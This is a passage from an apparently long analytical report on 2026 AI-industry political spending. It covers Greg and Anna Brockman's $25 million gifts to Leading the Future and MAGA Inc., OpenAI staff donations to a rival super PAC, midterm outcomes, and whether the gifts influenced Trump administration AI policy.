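Transformer's other evidence came from Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI. On May 3 he texted that four entities were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." Transformer later asked Leamer how he, Lehane and the two men running the super PAC divided their roles. He answered that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, and that Leading the Future funds his group.

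Both organizations rejected this. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, said that no group in the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone decide on candidates, policy and operations. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had "donated to or been involved with Build American AI."

Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, as QuitGPT's organizers and some journalists had done. Money from the couple could also have reached his nonprofit through Leading the Future without either of them donating to it directly. If so, his texts are compatible with the denials about money. Nobody has produced evidence of a payment by OpenAI.

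The remark about having a say is harder to dismiss. If Leamer meant Brockman, one of the network's executives believed that OpenAI's president had some influence over it, which conflicts with Hunt's account. But Leamer said the funders dealt with other people, so he may have known little about what they asked for or whether they got it.

If Lehane advised on creating the nonprofit Build American AI, the spokesperson's denial that OpenAI was "involved" is true only if his advice doesn't count as the company's.

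Leading the Future's positions also moved toward OpenAI's. In 2025 the super PAC and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. After OpenAI endorsed SB 315, Build American AI did too, and Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against Bores. These endorsements moved the network away from the super PAC's biggest donors, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which backed a group that had opposed both bills.

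This could reflect OpenAI's influence, but a lobbying group might do the same because voters wanted regulation. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 only after it had passed, when it gave up nothing by doing so. It also objected to the audit requirement, which would be surprising if it were taking orders from OpenAI, which had endorsed the bill.

Days after OpenAI condemned astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. This also counts slightly in OpenAI's favor, because the company would have been foolish to raise the subject if it had known about the accounts. It seems more likely that OpenAI couldn't see much of what the network was doing.

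The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, went too far in calling OpenAI's account "outright lies" and describing Leading the Future as Lehane's "brainchild." No sentence in the June 1 post has turned out to be false, and advising on a project is not the same as inventing it. But OpenAI omitted a fact that its employees would have wanted to know, since they had asked Lehane himself about the super PAC.

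OpenAI's claim that it did not pay for Leading the Future therefore holds up well. Its claim that it does not direct the group is supported only by statements from the two organizations, and one insider's texts suggest otherwise. Messages between Lehane, Brockman, Vlasto and Moffatt could settle the question, but none have become public.

### MAGA Inc. and Kate Rouch's reply

OpenAI's post did not mention MAGA Inc., although the Brockmans had given that group the same amount. The company's general rule would also cover that gift, because MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, is an outside political group and Brockman is an employee.

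Singling out Leading the Future was reasonable. The staff had asked about it, and because it works on AI policy, outsiders could easily think it speaks for the industry, whereas hardly anyone would think MAGA Inc. speaks for OpenAI on model testing.

But the omission was also convenient for OpenAI. Trump signed an executive order on government access to new AI models the day after the post, and a company with so much at stake would not want to appear to disown a gift to his super PAC. Nobody has shown that OpenAI left it out for this reason.

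In January Kate Rouch, then OpenAI's marketing chief, had used the gift that the company passed over in June.

| | Rouch's reply, January | OpenAI's statement, June 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Critics | Katie Miller and other conservatives | OpenAI staff and supporters of AI regulation |
| Charge | OpenAI's senior leaders are anti-Trump liberals | OpenAI is behind Leading the Future |
| Gift mentioned | $25 million to MAGA Inc. | Support for Leading the Future, with no amount |
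| Use of the gift | Proof that some leaders support Trump | A private act that doesn't represent the company |

Rouch's answer was about individual executives and OpenAI's was about the company's views, so the two are compatible. But OpenAI now called its employees' politics and its own advocacy "separate activities," a distinction Rouch had blurred, and did not correct her in the statement.

### Brockman's message to staff

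The argument inside the company continued after the statement. About ten days later, Brockman wrote to employees on Slack, "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company," and called it a distraction for people there. He told them that he and Anna had donated $25 million so far and had "no plans to donate more at this time."

Brockman said the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI even after the company had told everyone that it shouldn't. He was conceding that the distinction between his money and the company's wasn't working, though not that the gift was OpenAI's. He also left himself room to give again by saying he had no plans to do so "at this time."

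*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) includes a longer version of the message, in which Brockman added that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it." He may have meant changing the super PAC's course, which would imply that he thought he could and would support Leamer's remark that funders have a say. But he may have meant repairing the damage at OpenAI, and the sentence is too vague to be strong evidence for Leamer's remark.

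### Staff money for a rival super PAC

Some employees who complained also gave money to the opposing side. In June, Democratic organizers launched Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that backs candidates who favor tighter safety rules for AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described it as a $5 million effort by tech workers and unions to counter Silicon Valley's political money. Its receipts through June 30 were about $742,000.

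Seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000, WIRED reported in mid-July. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) lists $200,000 from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, and $5,000 each from Wolfe, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele. Cerón Uribe supplied about 93 percent of the total, although some reports described the employees as pooling their money.

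Cerón Uribe told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste without rules that hold companies accountable. He said Guardrails Alliance was pushing back against Brockman and other technology billionaires. He gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores, and his known donations came to at least $428,000.

Direct gifts to candidates involved more people. According to Transformer's early June tally, OpenAI employees had given Bores $50,000 in 18 contributions. They had also given $53,050 in 19 contributions to Scott Wiener, a California candidate for Congress who also supports AI safety laws. By mid-July, they had given about $220,000 in total to Bores, Wiener and a third candidate, Manny Rutinel. Pho and Waldron (2026) observed in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that these employees had aligned themselves with the politics of Anthropic,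 OpenAI's main competitor, where workers and executives gave to the same side.

Brockman and his wife had given Leading the Future about 116 times what the seven employees gave Guardrails Alliance. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Guardrails Alliance had nearly $400,000 in the bank at the end of June, compared with $31.5 million for Leading the Future.

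These donations partly support OpenAI's position that employees speak for themselves, since its president and its researchers funded opposing sides. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, told Inc. that the donations suggested staff felt able to oppose their leaders openly.

But a president's position differs from a research engineer's. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which wants more oversight of corporate political spending, told Inc. that boards should consider the reputational risk when an executive's personal politics overlap with the company's interests. His point applies to Brockman, who also represents OpenAI in politics. By October he had signed Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement on the company's behalf (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*). Few voters or lawmakers will keep track of whether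 he is acting for himself or for OpenAI.

### New policy staff, July to September

OpenAI hired policy staff with ties to both parties. The first was Dean Ball, who had been the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan. He was due to start on July 6 as head of a new team, Strategic Futures, which works on catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, job market disruption, and relations between AI companies and governments. Ball reports to Kwon, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*, so he is outside Lehane's global affairs team. In September, Axios reported three more hires, all on that team.

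| Hire | Job at OpenAI | Earlier work | Party ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Head of Strategic Futures | Trump White House AI adviser | Worked for a Republican administration |
| Jessica Schumer | Policy and partnerships in the Northeast | Chief of staff of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers; Amazon policy in New York | Democratic |
| Caulder Harvill-Childs | State policy and partnerships in the Southeast | Worked for Georgia's House speaker; Meta public policy | Republican |
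| Thomas MacLellan | State cyber defense policy | Security companies; National Governors Association | None reported |

No evidence supports reading this list as an answer to Katie Miller. The September hires came eight months after her post, and two of them are obviously explained by where they will work. Lehane wants large states to adopt similar AI rules until they amount to a national standard, an approach he calls "reverse federalism." That approach requires someone New York Democrats trust and someone Georgia Republicans trust.

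Ball's appointment fits Miller's complaint a little better, since he was a senior figure from Trump's administration. But OpenAI had good reason to want the person who wrote the government's AI plan, and Ball said he moved because AI governance was entering a phase with "more politics and higher stakes."

OpenAI also continued to support outside groups. Yildirim cited a late September Axios report that OpenAI was among the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new organization that plans to work with local politicians on standards for data centers and prevent bans on building them. This does not break the company's June 1 promises, which concerned super PACs, candidates and campaigns, but it is in tension with its assurance that it would argue its case "directly, transparently, and in our own name."

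### The second $25 million

The New York Times first reported on September 30 that the Brockmans would not pay the rest of their $50 million pledge to Leading the Future. It had obtained the Slack message from June. The Wall Street Journal and Semafor soon published their own accounts. Brockman had never announced the change, and representatives for the couple and for the super PAC declined to comment.

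Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI caused the reversal, and Semafor credited the employees in its headline. Brockman's message to staff is good evidence for this, because he said in the same passage that he felt terrible about the distraction and that he had no plans to give more.

Leading the Future had told the Times in February that the second payment would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, so it was already overdue when employees confronted Lehane in May. Their meeting cannot explain the initial delay. Earlier anger over the MAGA Inc. gift might, or the Brockmans may just have been slow to pay. But the employees probably did get the late payment canceled.

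The investor Ron Conway also regretted giving to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to a colleague quoted in the press in October. Conway had no staff of AI researchers to placate, so the group's growing unpopularity may have been enough to deter a donor.

The committee's filings confirm that the second $25 million did not arrive. Leading the Future (2026) reported $25.2 million in receipts for the first quarter, when Andreessen and Horowitz finished paying their pledge. The second-quarter figure below is the $75.8 million the committee had reported by June 30, minus earlier receipts. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the committee had reported no new donations for the third quarter.

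| Period in 2026 | Money received by Leading the Future | Room for another $25 million from the Brockmans? |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $25.2 million, nearly all from Andreessen and Horowitz | No |
| April to June | About $0.5 million | No |
| July to September | No new donations | No |

Some October coverage could give the impression that Brockman had donated again. On October 21, Rozen wrote for Reuters that Leading the Future was backed by a $25 million donation from the couple, referring to their 2025 gift, and that they had reportedly withdrawn a pledge for another $25 million. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 adapted her story as *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a headline that begins "OpenAI president donates $25 million." The article refers to the sum as the one disclosed "this time," which makes the gift sound new, although it also notes that the later pledge was withdrawn.

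The third-quarter filing covers only one committee and ends on September 30, so a gift in the last weeks of the campaign would appear only in a later report. No second gift from the couple to MAGA Inc. is publicly known, but in his message to staff about Leading the Future, Brockman made no promise about Trump's super PAC.

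## What followed in policy and in the midterm elections, to December 2026

By late November 2026, MAGA Inc. had spent almost all its money, including the Brockmans' $25 million, and Republicans had lost both houses of Congress. It is hard to judge whether the donation helped OpenAI with the Trump administration, because the administration already favored the AI industry before the donation and became tougher on it in the year after.

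### Where MAGA Inc.'s money went

On December 3, MAGA Inc. reported its finances for the last weeks of the campaign. It had started 2026 with $304.4 million. By November 23, it had raised another $170.3 million and spent $471.2 million, leaving $3.5 million. The opening balance included the Brockmans' $25 million gift, about 5.3 percent of the $474.7 million available in 2026.

MAGA Inc. sent most of the money to other committees. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that No Going Back PAC, formed in September 2026, received $265 million. Safety & Affordability PAC, also new, received about $61.5 million. MAGA Inc. does not track which donor's dollars pay for what, but dividing the Brockmans' gift in proportion to the group's spending shows roughly where their money went.

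| Use of MAGA Inc.'s money in 2026 | Amount | Proportional share of the Brockmans' $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| No Going Back PAC | $265 million | $14.0 million |
| Safety & Affordability PAC | $61.5 million | $3.2 million |
| Independent expenditures for or against candidates | $42.4 million | $2.2 million |
| Everything else, including other advertising, polling and field work | $102.3 million | $5.4 million |
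| Unspent on November 23 | $3.5 million | $0.2 million |

PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, which compiles FEC data, counts only $44.1 million spent for or against named candidates. That matches the $42.4 million in the table plus about $1.7 million from the 2025 Tennessee special election. The total is so low mainly because it leaves out money MAGA Inc. transferred to other groups. No Going Back PAC, for example, reports the advertisements it buys under its own name. By October 21, the three Trump groups that must disclose their donors had spent more than $256 million on advertising, according to AdImpact figures in PBS News' *Trump's political groups spend nearly $277 million in late midterm blitz* (2026).

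MAGA Inc. also paid for advertising that it did not report as independent expenditures. Greenwood found that in the second half of October the committee paid $31 million to Momentum Digital Strategy, an advertising firm, in support of Republican candidates. The committee reported only $7.8 million in independent expenditures from October 15 to November 23, including $7.2 million paid through a different firm to oppose one Texas Democrat. Advertisements that praised candidates without openly asking for votes may explain the gap, but the totals do not show what the advertisements said.

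The transfers make the Brockmans' money harder to trace. A voter who looked up No Going Back PAC's donors would find MAGA Inc., and would have to search that committee's older reports to find Greg and Anna Brockman.

### What Republicans got for it

Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and their largest House majority since 1990, according to Greenwood. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, won after MAGA Inc. spent $30.1 million opposing him and $7.5 million supporting his opponent, Ken Paxton.

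PaidForPolitics calculated that only 1 percent of MAGA Inc.'s direct spending in decided general election races backed the winner. The figure mostly reflects Texas, where the committee spent more than four-fifths of its candidate money. It also doesn't measure whether the advertisements worked, since they may have narrowed some defeats. The president's party almost always loses seats in midterms, and PBS News listed other problems for Republicans in 2026, including persistently high prices, Trump's low approval ratings and an unpopular war with Iran.

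The Brockmans may have hoped that their gift would help elect a Republican Congress to pass federal preemption of state AI laws, but the campaign it helped pay for ended with Democrats in control of both houses.

### Leading the Future's election record

The Brockmans' other $25 million made up about a third of what Leading the Future had raised by the end of September. The super PAC network made its biggest general election bet on a competitive race in South Carolina, where two of its committees spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline," according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). MAGA Inc. also spent $828,000 supporting Graham, so both of the couple's gifts went to committees that backed her.

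Leading the Future's clearest success came in June, when Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. The network had spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger AI safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent nearly twice as much to help him.

This success was narrow because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A defender of Leading the Future could answer that other lawmakers will now hesitate to write AI bills. Similar fear gave the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake its influence. But such a threat depends on winning races and on voters not turning against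 the sponsor.

Voters seemed to be turning against AI. Stan reported that they rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the night Graham lost. Before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two AI networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then cut back sharply. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

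Safe seats can make a super PAC look more successful than it is. Fairshake's spokesman claimed victories in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The day after the election, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with known results in which they had spent money. Those totals combine two industries, and cryptocurrency groups spent most of the money, so they don't give Leading the Future's own win rate, but they do show why its victories in safe seats deserve little credit.

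Some of the network's spending is also hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny, Sledge reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

### Federal AI policy before and after the gift

The timeline shows the main federal decisions on AI in relation to the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc.

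| Date | Federal action | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI | Almost 8 months before |
| May to July 2025 | House Republicans propose a ten-year ban on state AI laws; the Senate removes it | 2 to 4 months before |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan and the "woke AI" order on chatbots' answers | About 2 months before |
| **September 12, 2025** | **The Brockmans give $25 million to MAGA Inc.** | |
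| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws; officials withdraw a proposed reporting rule for AI companies | About 3 months after |
| May 2026 | Trump shelves an order on reviewing models before release | 8 months after |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order on government access to new models; export controls hit Anthropic | 9 months after |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord on AI safety | About a year after |

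If the gift bought anything, the most likely candidate is the December order. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025), the order lets the attorney general sue states whose AI laws go beyond a "minimally burdensome" national policy, or withhold funds from them. The center called the order an early return on technology companies' efforts to cultivate ties with Trump.

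The order gave the industry something it badly wanted and came after several large gifts. But Trump had already backed the ban in Congress, where it failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). An executive order was the obvious next step for a president who still wanted the policy after Congress had refused it, so he needed no new reason to sign, though the gift may have encouraged him.

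If the Brockmans donated to secure light regulation, they got little of it in 2026. By June, the administration's hands-off approach had given way to "company-specific interventions, voluntary frameworks and executive actions," according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). Some AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling the crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report cited in Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026).

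Tech Brew attributed the change mostly to new models. Anthropic's Mythos raised fears about cybersecurity, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 added to the pressure. David Sacks, who had championed deregulation as Trump's AI adviser, left in late March. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took over his role and were reportedly more concerned with security. The new models and the change in personnel outweighed any goodwill from Brockman's donation the previous September.

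### The order that Trump shelved

In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order asking AI companies to give the government early access to new models, with a 90-day window before release. A Lawfare analysis noted that a lab that took part would release its models later than one that did not, and that letting officials choose "trusted partners" for early access would help them influence which companies succeed.

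Some executives were already preparing to fly to Washington for the signing when Trump called it off. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had each spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Tech Policy Press. Trump told reporters that he didn't like parts of the order and feared it could slow the United States in its race with China. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, also attributed the reversal to the executives, although much of Trump's movement favored regulating AI.

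This is much better evidence of influence than the dates of the Brockmans' gift, because reporters identified who spoke to Trump, when, and what he did next. Musk was a MAGA Inc. donor, and Zuckerberg's company, Meta, had given to the inaugural fund. But Sacks had been Trump's adviser until two months earlier, so his access need not have come from money. Greg Brockman was not among the three callers. Their success was brief, since Trump signed an order on government access to new models less than two weeks later.

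### The September accord

The White House's September 2026 accord was voluntary. YAC News' *The Real AI Threat Isn’t the Machines. It’s Money, Power and Impunity* (2026) objected that all six signers' companies held federal contracts and that three had helped design the rules. Those three were also building the body that would certify the companies' supposedly independent auditors. On December 3, the White House said the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported.

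The industry had good reason to prefer promises it had helped write over a law. But the accord is poor evidence that the administration was rewarding the Brockmans for giving to MAGA Inc., because the same concession was available to Anthropic, a company the administration had spent months fighting. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, and Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic.

### The Lever's claim about a lost safeguard

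In September 2026 the investigative news site The Lever linked the gift to a particular decision. Its reporter Freddy Brewster described the pattern as "money in, regulations out," according to Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026).

The safeguard was a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to report on advanced models and the large computing clusters that train them. According to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, these reports would have been due every quarter. Federal officials said the rule was needed to prevent dangerous accidents. They withdrew it less than three months after the Brockmans' gift.

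Brewster also listed earlier gifts to MAGA Inc. of $5 million from Altman's Tools for Humanity, $5 million from Musk, and a combined $9 million that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave in March 2025. With the Brockmans' $25 million, these gifts total $44 million.

The chronology is accurate but omits the most important decision, which Trump made on his first day back in office when he rescinded Biden's October 2023 executive order, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed the rule under that order, so the rule lost its main source of political support almost eight months before the Brockmans gave anything. Its withdrawal therefore looks more like a delayed formality than a new decision.

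Brewster could reply that the rule was still legally viable. It also relied on the Defense Production Act, which Trump's action left in place, so a different administration official might have revived the proposal. His broader argument is stronger too, because he described a lobbying campaign as well as the donations, and Tools for Humanity gave its money a week before Trump took office, so that gift at least came before the decision to scrap Biden's order. But Trump had come to office promising to deregulate AI, and nothing in the timeline shows that he would have kept the rule without the industry's money. The Brockmans probably played little or no part in ending it.

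### The Brockmans' access to Trump

Greg Brockman had access to the White House before he was a major donor. According to the Revolving Door Project, he was invited there on January 21, 2025, when Trump unveiled Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center project with Oracle and SoftBank. The Brockmans also dined with Trump on September 4, before the gift. *Meet all 33 Silicon Valley power players at Trump's high-profile tech dinner* (Smith, 2025) lists Wiles and Sacks among the guests, so the Brockmans were in the same room as the officials who led AI policy then and later.

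The Brockmans appeared with Trump and his circle more often in the months that followed. Greg Brockman was one of fifty American executives at the November dinner for the Saudi crown prince. The Information reported that the couple posted pictures of themselves there with Sacks, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, and Musk, who was suing Brockman at the time. Brockman also reportedly traveled to Japan with Trump that fall.

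The couple later attended a private dinner with Trump and Google co-founder Sergey Brin at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, apparently in October 2026. InternetUA's *Дружина співзасновника OpenAI стала одним із найбільших спонсорів Республіканської партії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Vanity Fair profile of Anna Brockman, reports the dinner. In it, Greg Brockman describes the couple as donors who care about one issue, AI. If the date is right, the couple still had access to Trump months after Greg told OpenAI's staff that they had no plans to give Leading the Future more money.

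The change from official events to a small private dinner fits the idea that the gift brought the Brockmans closer to Trump. But OpenAI also became more important to the government over the same period, and Brin's presence shows that other technology leaders received similar invitations.

### What timing can and cannot show

A decision that follows a gift may have nothing to do with it. Donors often support officials who already agree with them, and Brockman praised Trump's approach to AI eight days before he gave to MAGA Inc., so the policy may explain the gift. The rising value of AI could also explain both, since it gave AI executives more reason to donate and the president more reason to invite them to dinner and write AI policy.

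A related weakness of lists of rewarded donors is that they don't show whether a gift led to the reward. The Brennan Center notes that Jared Isaacman gave MAGA Inc. $2 million and became the head of NASA. But Trump had first nominated him in December 2024, then withdrew the nomination during Trump's feud with Musk. The gift may have helped Isaacman regain the nomination, or Trump may have returned to his original choice. To measure the value of giving, a researcher would also need data on donors who got nothing and people who got similar jobs without giving.

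Political scientists and economists have found ways around some of these problems. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published a field experiment on access in 2016. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members of the group who had donated to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that these people were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they were told they would be meeting donors. Because the offices were assigned at random, the difference must come from whether they were told the attendees were donors.

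In *All the President's Friends* (2020), Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang matched White House visitor logs from 2009 to 2015 with companies' records. They found that companies' share prices rose more than usual around their executives' meetings with senior officials, and that the companies won more government contracts afterward. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, because an executive might get a meeting when his company's business with the government is already growing. To address this, Brown and Huang looked at Trump's surprise victory in 2016. Afterward, companies with access to Obama's White House did worse on the stock market than similar companies without it.

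Research on how donations affect policy gives the critics less support. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress and found that in about three-quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to work in the wrong direction. In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies that had backed narrow winners with companies that had backed narrow losers. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The companies that had backed winners gained no meaningful advantage in market value.

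This research makes it plausible that the $25 million helped keep the Brockmans close to Trump, and gives less reason to think that it changed his policy. But most of it concerns Congress, where legal limits keep contributions small and one member rarely decides anything alone, while a president can shelve an order after a few phone calls. None of these studies examined a gift of this size to a sitting president's super PAC, so their weak results on policy may not apply to Trump.

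The administration's methods in 2026 make the problem worse. Axios found that the administration had published few standards for its dealings with AI companies and given little guidance on what it expected. When officials decide case by case, a friendly relationship is worth more to a company, and outsiders find it harder to detect favoritism because they have no rule to compare a decision with.

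### Anthropic as a comparison

Trump officials also called Anthropic "woke," a charge aimed more at the company than at the answers of its model, Claude. Anthropic fared much worse than OpenAI. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), the Defense Department cut Anthropic off in February 2026 over its limits on military uses of Claude, and in June the government imposed export controls on the company after Amazon reported a vulnerability to jailbreaking (tricking a model into bypassing its safety rules).

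Adam Thierer, a researcher at a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic." In a comment quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he warned against a system that punishes "politically unfavored actors." Thierer generally opposes heavy regulation, so he had little reason to defend Anthropic's views on it.

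The Pentagon dispute is the part of this comparison that best supports the critics. If OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the same restrictions, as their public statements suggested, something else must explain their different treatment, and the Brockmans' $25 million donation is one possible explanation. However, contracts that sound similar in public statements can differ in important ways, such as who decides whether a use is allowed. OpenAI was also offering to fill a gap that Anthropic's refusal had just created.

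The two companies differed in several other ways that could have affected how officials treated them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known political money | $25 million from the Brockmans to MAGA Inc. and $25 million to Leading the Future | $1 million from Amodei to Public First; millions from the company to a related nonprofit, not for use in elections |
| Preemption of state AI laws | Supported it in 2025 | Backed a network that wants stronger safeguards |
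| Pentagon | Signed a deal in February 2026 | Refused the department's terms |
| Model that worried officials in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos |

Anthropic's quarrel with the administration also began long before Brockman's gift became public. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. This view was common among Trump's officials and unfriendly to Anthropic, which had built its reputation on warnings about AI. Decker's opinion article *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026) went further and blamed the restrictions on the company's own lobbying for regulation and export controls. That account is one-sided, since lobbying for a general rule does not invite officials to single out one company, but it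 offers an explanation unrelated to donations.

Axios reported in July that two companies had already faced export control threats, licensing requirements and negotiations with several agencies over their new models, and that other labs would soon go through the same process. OpenAI, too, was therefore either already subject to the new system or about to be.

A better way to judge the gift's effect would be to compare OpenAI with a lab that had equally advanced models and whose leaders had given nothing to Trump's committees and had not fought with the Pentagon. If officials treated that lab as well as OpenAI, the money probably made little difference. Anthropic can't be used for this comparison because it opposed the administration on policy, refused its military terms and helped fund the other side in the midterms.
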